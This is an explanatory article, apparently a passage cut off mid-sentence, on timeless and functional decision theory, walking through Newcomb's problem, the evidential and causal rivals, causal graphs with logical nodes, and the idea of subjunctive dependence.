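# Timeless decision theory and subjunctive dependence between agents and predictors

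## Newcomb's problem and the dispute over what a choice can affect

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out in 2009 and 2010. A decision theory is a rule for choosing an act based on what one believes and wants. Older theories have the agent compare her possible acts, whereas TDT has her choose as if she were fixing the output of the abstract computation that her reasoning carries out. On this view, her act follows from that output, and so does an accurate prediction of it that someone else has already made. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later named this relation subjunctive dependence. An event depends subjunctively on a function when the event would have differed had the function's output differed. They used this idea to build a successor to TDT called functional decision theory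 (FDT).

Both theories grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about boxes that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

### The boxes and the sums

An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice, put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone, and left.

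Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts, while Nozick required only that the agent have enormous confidence in the predictor. To rule out some easy solutions, Nozick also specified that the predictor does not see the future and that nothing the agent does now can change what he did. He examined her beforehand and inferred her later choice from her state at the time.

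Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the expected outcome is, given the news that the act was done. The agent takes each possible outcome *o* of an act *a*, multiplies its value by its probability conditional on *a*, and adds up the results:

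EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) · P(*o* | *a*)

If money is all she cares about and the predictor is 99% accurate, the two sums are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure. This is a slip: two pages later they give $990,000 for a sum with the same probabilities.)

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. It would still recommend one-boxing if the predictor were much less accurate. If *p* is his accuracy, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*. One-boxing is worth more whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. The threshold is this low only because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. If the hidden prize were $10,000, he would have to be right more than 55% of the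 time.

The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that a predictor's good track record does not by itself supply the probabilities that EDT needs, a point Schmidtz and Wright (2008) repeat in a footnote in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. If 99% of people one-box, a predictor who always predicts one-boxing is right 99% of the time. But every opaque box is then full, and the few two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 each. The calculations above require a predictor who is right about 99% of one-boxers and also 99% of two-boxers, which both sides of the dispute normally grant.

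### The case for both boxes

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the outcomes they would cause. Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave a standard statement of the theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, holding that a person weighing a major decision should ask of each act what would happen if she performed it. An agent who asks this about the boxes notices first that the money is already either in place or absent.

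| | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The lower row pays $1,000 more in either column, so decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) states the principle that the causal theorist relies on: if she prefers A to B both when X is true and when X is false, and her choice cannot causally affect X, then she should prefer A to B. She doesn't need to estimate the probability *q* that the million is there, because one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

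An example in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the argument for two-boxing harder to dismiss. The agent has a friend who helped to fill the boxes and who has agreed to signal which choice would be better for her. Whether the opaque box is empty or full, the friend will signal "take both", because doing so gets her an extra $1,000. The agent therefore knows the advice before she receives it, and if she one-boxes, she acts against what anyone with all the facts would tell her to do.

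A one-boxer can reply that the table has been drawn up to suit the conclusion. Schmidtz and Wright set beside it a second table of the same problem, with the columns sorted by whether the predictor was right:

| | The predictor was right | The predictor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The payoffs have not changed, but neither row now has the higher payoff in both columns. The better choice therefore depends on how probable each column is. The first has a probability of 99%, so one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff.

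We need a criterion for choosing between the tables, because dominance reasoning can go wrong in ordinary life. The textbook's example is a student who reasons that she will either pass or fail her exam, that either way she would have more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed when studying changes the odds. Everyone accepts that the columns of a dominance table must be independent of the rows, but they disagree about the kind of independence. EDT requires *probabilistic* independence, meaning that learning which act the agent chooses doesn't change the probability of any column. The first table fails that test badly. CDT requires *causal* independence, meaning that the agent's act has no influence on the column, and the first table passes.

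In an early reply on behalf of one-boxing, many readers who wrote to *Scientific American* (1974) about the problem objected that the dominance argument assumes the million in the box is probabilistically independent of the choice, when it is not. They were right that it is not independent, but saying that the argument assumes independence begs the question against causal theorists, who never assumed it. Pointing out that one-boxers end up richer does not help either, since two-boxers answer, as David Lewis did in *Why Aincha Rich*, that the riches were reserved for the irrational.

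Schmidtz and Wright themselves would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no effect on the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule out an effect. If the choice does influence the contents, one-boxing gains $979,000; if it does not, one-boxing costs $1,000. Even under CDT, then, an agent who sees more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of influence should take only the opaque box. The two theories therefore disagree about Newcomb's problem only for an agent who is all but certain about the causal facts, which is why writers describing the problem stress so heavily that the predictor has finished his work.

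### Causal graphs and interventions

The claim "her act has no influence on the column" can be made exact with a causal graph, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The graph consists of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its direct effect.

In a garden, the season affects how often it rains and how often the gardener runs the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler each make the path wet, and a wet path is slippery. So arrows run from *season* to *rain* and to *sprinkler*, from those two to *wet*, and from *wet* to *slippery*. Suppose half the days of the year fall in a dry season, when it rains on 10% of days and the sprinkler runs on 80%. On the other days, the figures are 60% for rain and 10% for the sprinkler. Somebody who *sees* the sprinkler running learns that the season is probably dry, and should put the chance of rain that day at about 16%.

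Somebody who *turns* the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season from doing so, and the chance of rain stays at its yearly average of 35%. Her act is an intervention. It sets one variable directly, cuts that variable off from its usual causes, and changes only its effects. The path becomes wet and slippery, while the rain and season stay as they were. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation and substitutes the chosen value wherever the variable occurs in the other equations.

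EDT treats the agent's own choice as an observation and weighs outcomes by P(*o* | *a*), the probability of outcome *o* given that she is seen to do *a*. CDT treats the choice as an intervention, written do(*a*) in Pearl's notation, and weighs outcomes by P(*o* | do(*a*)), the probability of *o* given that something sets her act to *a*.

CDT's graph of Newcomb's problem starts from the agent's predisposition, the state of mind that the predictor examined. Arrows run from the predisposition to her act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and from both the act and the contents to the payout. The act and the contents correlate strongly because they share an ancestor, but no path of arrows leads from the act to the contents. When the CDT agent considers one-boxing, she sets the act to "one box" and cuts the arrow from her predisposition to the act. This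 can change only the payout, since nothing else is downstream of the act. The probability of the prediction stays the same whether she considers one-boxing or two-boxing, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent will take both boxes under any version of CDT that makes the act causally independent of the prediction, whether or not that version uses a graph. A one-boxer who wants to keep the method of intervention must therefore intervene on something other than the act. Yudkowsky adds a variable, the logical node, which stands for the unknown output of a known computation.

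### Nozick's question

Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, without much confidence that he had fully understood the problem. He asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from other cases in which an act correlates with a bad condition without causing it, since almost nobody thinks it sensible to avoid the act in those cases.

In one of Nozick's cases, as Schmidtz and Wright retell it, Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One died of an inheritable disease that is associated with an inclination toward academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but he reasons that if he becomes an athlete instead, he is less likely to be the sick man's son, and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis. Joe's parentage is already settled, and his choice can at most be evidence of it. The causal theorist views the contents of the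 opaque box the same way.

Yudkowsky works with a case of the same shape. People who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. Then a second study turns up a gene. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, against 99% of those who abstain; among everyone else the rates are 8% and 11%. Gum protects both groups. Chewers die more often only because the gene gives its carriers a taste for gum as well as weak throats. If, say, 95% of chewers carry it and 5% of abstainers do, about 85% of chewers will die of abscesses and about 15% of abstainers. (The overall rates that Yudkowsky quotes, 90% and 10%, cannot come from his own table, since no mixture of 89% and 8% reaches 90%. The point survives.)

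CDT recommends chewing the gum. The simplest form of EDT recommends abstaining, because chewing is evidence that one has the harmful gene. Some defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who has already noticed her craving for gum learns nothing more about her genes by chewing it. But, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, a version of EDT modified in this way also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. None of these theories therefore recommends both chewing the gum and leaving the $1,000 behind.

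Yudkowsky's first answer is a test that uses the causal theorist's own standards. A CDT agent who is offered a binding commitment to one-box, before the predictor has examined her, will accept it. The commitment would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, and at 99% accuracy it raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. But she will turn down a binding commitment never to chew gum, even if it is free, because it cannot remove the gene and would raise her risk of an abscess whether she has the gene or not. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison using a smoker with a lesion that causes both the wish to smoke and cancer. They conclude that two problems which CDT itself treats so differently must differ in some way that matters to decision.

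Newcomb's problem and the gum problem do differ, and a causal theorist can explain how without conceding anything. A commitment made before the prediction helps to cause it, whereas no commitment comes before the gene. Once the predictor has left, that difference is gone, and CDT treats the boxes like the gum. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent who could rewrite her own reasoning would stop using CDT in future problems of this kind but keep using it in any that had already begun. They count this against CDT, though they say the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the inconsistency over time as rational.

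So the test shows that the prediction responds to how the agent is going to reason, whereas the gene does not. It leaves open whether her reasoning *now*, in front of the boxes, is related to the prediction in a way that should count in her choice. A causal theorist says it is not, because only causal relations count and her reasoning now cannot cause a prediction that has already been made. A defender of TDT has to identify another relation and show that it is more than the correlation that misled Joe.

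### From Nozick to functional decision theory

Much of the material for that attempt predated TDT. After Nozick's essay, Gibbard and Harper separated the two kinds of expected utility in a paper that circulated as a discussion paper in January 1976 and was published two years later. Douglas Hofstadter, whom Yudkowsky names as a forerunner, argued for what he called superrationality. He held that players who know they all reason equally well should expect to reach the same answer, and should each pick the answer that is best when everyone picks it. Hofstadter was writing about cooperation between like-minded players, and his idea applies to a predictor only if the predictor somehow shares the agent's reasoning.

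Gary Drescher came closer to TDT in a 2006 book, which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the works that anticipate their own. In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* he proposed that, in a sufficiently deterministic universe, an agent has a choice about some things that her action cannot cause. Yudkowsky's first posts on TDT followed in 2009 and the long manuscript in 2010. He and Soares published FDT in 2017. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein defended it in a 2020 paper, in which they state that EDT gets Newcomb's problem right and CDT gets it wrong. Joyce had written that he was "convinced that causal decision theory has it right here", and Sjölander complains that neither side gives a formal reason for its verdict.

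## How timeless decision theory treats a choice as the output of a computation

Yudkowsky argues in two steps for intervening on a logical node rather than on the physical act. First, he argues that anyone who reasons with causal graphs, whatever their view of Newcomb's problem, needs variables for the results of calculations they have not yet done. This step is only about what to believe, and he supports it with bets on the result of a multiplication. Then he treats a decision as one of these uncalculated results.

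### Two calculators and a bet

*Timeless Decision Theory* describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, each will multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer, and no signal can travel fast enough for either to influence the other. An observer has already examined both transistor by transistor and is satisfied that they will do the multiplication correctly. She has not done it herself, but someone trustworthy has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of 50%.

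A sensible bettor in her position would give a 50% probability that both displays will show 669186, because the displays are going to agree. An ordinary causal graph gives 25%. Its arrows run from the factory that made the calculators to each calculator, and from each calculator to its display. Nothing else connects the displays, and since she has already inspected the calculators, learning more about the factory wouldn't help her. The graph therefore makes the displays independent, so their probabilities are multiplied, 50% × 50%.

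| Mongolia | Neptune | Ordinary graph | Sensible bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with bets. The observer might eagerly pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, and the same for one that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669168. But she would not pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if *both* happen, since they can't. Someone betting by the graph would buy it at that price, because the graph's figures make it worth $25. The observer would also happily pay $2 for a ticket that wins $2.10 if *at least one* happens, since one must. The graph's figures make that ticket worth less than $1.58, so someone betting by them would turn down a certain profit of ten cents.

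Some statisticians would object that the product of two numbers is not random, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky answers that a probability measures somebody's ignorance, and that we already use probabilities for things that have been settled, such as a die roll written inside a sealed envelope. He also asks the objector to choose between being shot if the product is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Anyone who hasn't done the multiplication should choose the first, and enough choices of this sort would reveal a number very close to 50%. Even if the objector refuses to call that number a probability, a decision theory needs some number to multiply by the value of an outcome, and it can use this one.

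### The logical node

The ordinary graph fails because it violates the Markov condition. A causal graph computes each variable from its direct causes plus a background term for all other, unknown influences. The Markov condition requires the background terms of different variables to be independent. When it holds and neither of two variables causes the other, once we know all their common causes, we can learn nothing more about one from the other (unless we have also observed a common effect). Statisticians say the common causes *screen off* each variable from the other.

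When a causal graph wrongly treats two variables as independent, the usual fix is to add their missing common cause. Suppose someone rolls a die and sends the result in sealed envelopes to helpers in Mongolia and on Neptune, who each roll another die and add it to the number in their envelope. A total of 10 in Mongolia means that the first roll was at least 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. A graph without the first die misses this dependence. Adding a variable for that die fixes the graph, because the totals are independent once the first roll is known.

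In the calculator example, there is no physical variable left to add, because the observer has already inspected everything. She still expects the displays to match. The only relevant fact she lacks is the value of 678 × 987, so Yudkowsky adds that value to the graph as a variable, called the logical node, with an arrow to each display. If the calculator in Mongolia shows 669186, she can infer the node's value, and from that what the calculator on Neptune shows. Once she knows the node's value, any remaining uncertainty, such as whether a stray cosmic ray has hit a transistor, is independent again, and the Markov condition holds.

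We learn about the node only through physical processes that we trust to track it, such as a calculator, pencil and paper, or mental arithmetic. In the post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines three slightly unreliable calculators working out 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. We would treat each display as evidence about a single correct answer, just as we treat the readings of three thermometers as evidence about one temperature.

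In Yudkowsky's account, the arrow from a number to a screen means that our uncertainty about a computation follows the same rules as our uncertainty about a cause. He does not claim that arithmetic physically acts on the display or that computations exist in some Platonic realm. A mind that knew everything its beliefs implied would know the product as soon as it had inspected the calculators, so it would not need a node for the computation. He also points out that fundamental physics contains no object called a "calculator", yet a graph with a node of that name still gives good predictions.

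This makes the node easier to accept, but it also limits what the bets can show. The arrows in the garden graph could be used to reason both about seeing the sprinkler run and about turning it on. For a logical node, the bets support only reasoning from observation, because no experimenter can set 678 × 987 to a different value and check whether the displays change. The observer could therefore accept the node as a way to organize her beliefs and still doubt that it makes sense to intervene on it.

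### Andy and his copy

The second step puts the agent's own decision into the graph as a logical node. Part of Yudkowsky's argument for this doesn't depend on there being a predictor. Decisions have causes, so a complete graph should include them, but we can forget this when we intervene on an act by cutting it off from its causes. Medical researchers toss a coin to decide which patients get a drug because their own choices would be influenced by facts about the patients. Someone testing whether wetting a path causes rain should also toss a coin, because otherwise she may keep postponing the trial until the rain stops.

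Yudkowsky represents a decision as a *computation* because the same reasoning, like the same multiplication, may take place more than once. In his usage, a computation such as 678 × 987 has fixed inputs and so has the same output wherever anyone carries it out, whereas an algorithm such as "multiply by *X*" can give different outputs for different inputs. A decision is then the output of a way of reasoning applied to particular beliefs, wants and observations.

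To give a clear case of one decision made in two places, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, so that experimenters can copy him exactly and replay his surroundings. Readers who doubt that this could happen to a human can imagine another kind of agent. Andy arrives at 7 a.m. and the experimenters copy him. They play the copy a recording saying that the opaque box has already been filled or left empty, then ask him to choose. If the copy takes only the opaque box, they put the million dollars in it. If he takes both boxes, they leave it empty. At 8 a.m. they play the same recording to Andy, for whom it is true, and he chooses.

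Nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can causally affect the box, so the case keeps the feature that causal theorists base their argument on. But unless the hardware fails, the copy must make the same choice as Andy, just as the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune must give the same answer. Someone who had examined Andy completely at 7 a.m., but couldn't work out what he was going to do, would still expect the two choices to match. As with the calculators, her graph needs a logical node for the output of Andy's deliberation. Arrows run from this node to Andy's act and to the copy's act, and from the copy's act to the contents of the box. If she thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box, she should think the box is 60% likely to be full, and so should Andy.

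Whether real predictors resemble Andy's copy is a separate matter, and Yudkowsky says that he will relax the assumption of an exact copy later.

### Where to intervene

According to the manuscript, anyone can accept that graph without committing to a timeless way of choosing. The dispute about Newcomb's problem then becomes a dispute about which variable to set. A causal theorist could use the logical node for forecasting and still intervene on Andy's act, in which case the box's contents stay the same and Andy should take both boxes. If the theorist intervenes on the node instead, the copy's act and the box's contents change along with Andy's act, and Andy should take only one box.

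Yudkowsky argues for the node with the example of Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. When Bob sees another player take only the opaque box, he predicts that it contains a million dollars. But when he imagines taking only the opaque box himself, he expects it to be empty. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has stopped using the graph he used to predict all the other games, as if he were a special case. He also objects that, if the predictor works by running a copy of Bob, Bob is imagining a world in which one computation gives two different outputs. We can reason sensibly about a mathematical claim that may turn out to be false, as people did about Fermat's Last Theorem before it was proved, but Bob can see the contradiction in his world while he is imagining it.

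The first complaint is weaker than it looks, because every intervention cuts an arrow, and a person who turns on the sprinkler isn't treating herself as a special case. Yudkowsky writes out the causal theorist's reply to the second complaint. Suppose that an outside force, unknown to the predictor, makes Bob's hand press the "one box" button. Bob would then get nothing, as he expected, and no computation would have given two outputs, because the press would not have come from his reasoning.

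Bob asks what would happen if his hand moved differently while his reasoning stayed the same, whereas the timeless theorist asks what would happen if the reasoning ended differently. The second question seems closer to the one a deliberating agent faces, since she is deciding what to conclude. A causal theorist can reply that only the act affects her winnings, however it came about.

Yudkowsky also concedes that his own agent imagines impossible worlds. Her computation has only one output, so it cannot choose any of the other options she considers. He claims only that she does not yet know which options are impossible, whereas Bob can see his own contradiction.

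Bob can also lose money by relying on past frequencies to forecast what the predictor has done. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box on 63 of 100 past occasions, and Bob takes 63% as the chance that it is full now. He is then offered a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full, returning $500 if it is. By his estimate the bet has an expected gain of $215, so he presses the button. But the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left the opaque one empty, so Bob leaves with $900 instead of the $1,000 he would have had without the bet. Yudkowsky grants that Bob can avoid this loss by working out beforehand that he will take both boxes. The example therefore shows that a causal agent must predict her own choice to bet well, but not that she should take one box.

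### The decision rule

The 2010 manuscript gives the timeless procedure only in words. The agent's computation works out how good the world would be for each output that it might return, and returns the best one. Yudkowsky put off the formal version because he wanted to add some further steps, and the manuscript ends without it. The post of 2009 does contain a formula. In slightly tidied notation, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* tells the agent to choose

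argmax over *A* of Σ Utility(*O*) · P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

The letter *A* stands for an act open to her and *O* for a possible outcome. The sum runs over all the outcomes, and "argmax" picks the act with the highest total. So far this is the familiar expected-utility sum, and the novelty lies inside the probability:

- "This computation" is the evaluation of this very formula.
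- The symbol □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". To find the probability, the agent intervenes on the logical node for her computation and sets it to *A*.
- "Rest of universe" stands for the other facts she takes as given, including the state in which her computation started.

If Andy sets the node to "one box", he and his copy both take one box, the experimenters fill that box, and he gets $1,000,000. If he sets it to "both boxes", they leave that box empty and he gets $1,000. The formula therefore returns "one box" for both Andy and his copy.

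The phrase "this computation" makes the formula refer to itself, which may look illegitimate. Yudkowsky says that one would write it with a Gödelian diagonal, a standard device from logic, and programmers have an equivalent trick called quining. For example, suppose an instruction has a blank in it: "Build the text that results from putting a quoted copy of ___ into its own blank." If the blank is filled with a quoted copy of that instruction, the finished instruction builds its own text. A program can refer to its own text in the same way, without containing an endless series of copies.

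The other worry is that the program might run forever. If it had to work out what it will choose before calculating what to choose, it would call itself, that call would make another, and so on. The intervention prevents this because, when assessing *A*, the program takes *A* as its output and calculates what follows, without working out its real output.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another post from 2009, Yudkowsky applies this to a puzzle from Gary Drescher. An agent chooses among numbered acts, each worth its own number. She works out that act 7 is worth 7. Then she considers act 6 and reasons: "I always choose the best act. So if I chose act 6, it would have to be worth at least 7." But act 6 is worth only 6. Her mistake is to reason backwards from the supposed choice to the reasons for it. The timeless rule prevents this because the intervention cuts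 the link between the output and the reasons for it, so she considers only the output's consequences.

Drescher also wondered whether the theory assumes its conclusion by stipulating that a change to one instance of a computation changes all the others. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the calculators. Suppose we have inspected the agent's program and the predictor's, and still expect the act and the prediction to match. Neither causes the other, so the Markov condition requires a common ancestor that we have not observed, and the unknown output of the agent's computation is the obvious candidate. He invited anyone to produce a different causal graph that fits the same facts. This is a good reason to put a node for that output upstream of the prediction, but we have only the arguments about Bob as reasons to intervene on that node rather than on the act.

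### Why the agent first takes account of her starting state

When CDT treats an act as an intervention, it cuts the act off from its causes and discards whatever the act would have revealed about them. The resulting forecasts can be badly wrong even when CDT recommends the right act.

In the chewing-gum case, suppose that half the population carries the harmful gene and that an agent who craves gum is 95% likely to carry it. If she ignores her craving and uses the population figure, she estimates her risk of a fatal abscess at 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she abstains. She is right to chew, but she underestimates both risks, which are actually about 85% and 95%.

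The timeless agent therefore *conditions* on the starting state of her computation, meaning what she knows about her own wants, beliefs and circumstances, before she intervenes on its output. Her craving tells her that she probably has the gene, so she raises her estimate of the risk for both options alike. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the gene, so she loses no information by cutting the node off from its causes. She compares a risk of 85% with gum to 95% without it, and chews the gum. This resembles the tickle defence, but the tickle defence also leads to two-boxing. The timeless rule does not, because however well Andy knows his own starting state, he does not yet know what it will lead him to choose, and the contents of the box depend on that choice.

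*Timeless Decision Theory* draws the same contrast in a graph. The gene has an arrow to the person's act because it helps determine *which* computation the person's brain carries out. It has no arrow to the output of any computation, since a gene cannot change what a given computation outputs. No output has an arrow to the gene either, so intervening on the output does not change the gene.

The method requires an agent who can observe her own starting state. Yudkowsky admits in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that his formulation of the theory does not cover an agent who cannot tell what she wants.

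### Determining the future without changing it

Yudkowsky thinks a confused idea of change explains why many people will still feel that nothing Andy decides can make any difference to the box, because it is already full or empty.

An egg that is whole at 7 a.m. and broken at 8 a.m. has changed, because its state differs between two times. But the egg's state at 8 a.m. next Tuesday has only one value, so it can't change in this way. People who say they have "changed the future" have actually changed their forecast, since they expected one thing before they acted and expect another now. In this sense nobody can change the future any more than the past, but we don't conclude that acting is pointless.

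Yudkowsky proposes that we speak of *determining* an outcome instead of "changing" it. Andy's decision determines what he does at 8 a.m., even if physics already fixes that decision, because his deliberation is part of the physics. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imagined world where choices make no difference. In that world, an author has written a novel and uses hidden machines to force living people to act it out. Whatever they decide, the machines push events back onto the written course. We have no reason to think that our world contains such machines.

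Yudkowsky tests the idea on a version of Newcomb's problem by the writer Martin Gardner. The second box is now transparent and contains a large number, and the player wins the million if the number is prime. She can't tell whether it is, but the predictor chose a prime only if he expected her to take that box alone. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no act of will can change our own decisions either, since each has only one value, but that we still determine them.

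This refutes the argument that Andy's choice cannot matter because the contents of the box are fixed, but it doesn't show that his choice determines them. Joe's parentage was also fixed, and his choice of career did not determine who his father was. To distinguish the two cases, Yudkowsky still needs the arrow from the logical node to the prediction.

### Functional decision theory's equation

Yudkowsky and Soares state their successor theory in a form that makes the comparison with CDT easy. An agent has a probability distribution *P*, a graph *G* and observations *x*, and *V* is the value of the outcome. E(*V* | …) is the value she expects under the stated condition. CDT selects

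argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

and FDT selects

argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*))

The quotation marks, which replace underlining in the original, indicate a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever FDT outputs when given exactly these inputs. The agent needs this variable but doesn't need to know its value, so the self-reference isn't a problem.

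The CDT agent sets a physical fact about what her body does, whereas the FDT agent sets a logical fact about what her decision function returns. Unlike CDT, FDT uses the observation *x* to pick out which variable to set. FDT also replaces "this computation" in the 2009 formula with a named mathematical function and its inputs, and makes the graph an explicit input.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a graph that already shows what depends on what, and reuse Pearl's *do* operator. They would have preferred an operator that let the agent suppose any mathematical statement true and adjust all its other beliefs to fit. The agent could then calculate, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They report that it is not clear how to define such an operator, so they use the graph instead.

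They apply the equation to Newcomb's problem, with an agent called Fiona and a predictor who is 99% accurate. In her graph, arrows lead from the FDT variable to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the opaque box. The prediction also depends on a separate chance event, which is whether the predictor gets it right.

1. Fiona sets the variable to "one box". Her act becomes one-boxing, the predictor has foreseen it with a probability of 99%, and the box is full with the same probability. The expected payoff is $990,000.
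2. She sets the variable to "both boxes". The box is now full with a probability of only 1%. The expected payoff is $11,000.
3. The first figure is higher, so FDT returns "one box", and she takes one box.

EDT gives the same figures, but Fiona reaches them by an intervention. If her graph had no arrow from the variable to the prediction, the probability of a full box would have been the same in both steps, and she would have taken both boxes.

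Fiona can follow this reasoning herself, so she knows that she is going to one-box and is 99% sure that the million is there. One could object that she should then take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she has to consider what two-boxing would involve. Her decision function would have to return "both boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. When she imagines a different act, she also imagines a different output from the function that produces it. She does this without believing that any signal travels back in time.

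They use the same reply to reject the argument from dominance. The causal theorist compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed. In their view, this is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If we instead hold fixed the link between function and prediction, one-boxing does better. They argue that each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot be a neutral test between theories. That seems right, and it means their own notion of dominance isn't a neutral test either.

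### What Yudkowsky left open

Yudkowsky claimed in 2009 that, given a correctly set up graph, his rule would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He also listed what was missing from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He had no general method for drawing graphs that include the unknown results of computations, and he expected trouble with computations that depend on other computations, correlate with others only uncertainly, or reason about others in the abstract without simulating them exactly.

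The last case matters most for Newcomb's problem, since a predictor may well have no copy to run. The 2010 manuscript handles it by drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaching a probability of error. Yudkowsky calls his reasoning for this somewhat ad hoc and identifies a deeper difficulty. In a chain of causes from A to B to C to D, someone who knows A can still learn more about D by observing B or C, whereas in a chain of proofs, A already implies D. He doubts that causal graphs, which suit chains of causes, also suit chains of proofs. He also gives no method for assigning probabilities to unknown results, and suggests asking a human mathematician for the time being.

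Another gap concerns agents who respond to each other's reasoning. In a comment on the 2009 post, a reader described a game in which someone submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Each TDT program knows which program was submitted, and assigns equal probability to playing against it or against another TDT program. If the submitted program runs CDT, a TDT program expects 2.5 from cooperating (half a chance of 5) and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT program defects and gets 6, whereas a submitted TDT program would have cooperated and gotten 5. A TDT agent should therefore submit CDT, even though TDT is supposed to recommend itself.

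Yudkowsky answered that the original theory covers only problems in which the other party responds directly to what the agent does. Here the TDT programs respond to how her choice depends on theirs, which he had already listed as an open problem. He added that they might adopt a policy of defecting against anyone who submits CDT, but this raises the question of who moves first when each side is reasoning about the other, which he also could not answer.

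In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares still considered how to draw the graph to be perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl had explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but they knew of no comparable account for logical arrows and were unsure whether Pearl's framework could supply one. In their treatment of Newcomb's problem, they drew the arrow from Fiona's decision function to the prediction by hand, and her choice of one box depends on that arrow.

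## What subjunctive dependence is, and how it differs from causation and correlation

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function, even if neither system influences the other. For example, two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336 if they work properly. An occasional fault weakens the dependence without removing it. The arrow from Fiona's decision function to the prediction represents this kind of dependence.

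"Subjunctive" is the grammatical mood of "would have". An event depends on a function if the event would have been different had the function's output been different. Since 6288 + 1048 can only equal 7336, asking what would have happened if it had equaled something else means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a good account of such suppositions as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

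### The scribe and the pink calculators

If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends causally on the display. The note also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares call causal dependence a special case of subjunctive dependence.

The calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had chosen a green one for herself, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. The colours match, but neither depends on the other, causally or subjunctively.

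The scribe does not add anything up, so her case doesn't fit a definition that requires two systems to compute the same function. It fits a looser definition, under which one thing depends on another if it would have been different had the other been different. FDT needs the looser definition because the money in the opaque box doesn't compute anything either.

Suppose that the pink calculator in Tokyo is also adding 6288 and 1048. We can then compare tampering with the Paris display and supposing that the sum itself were different:

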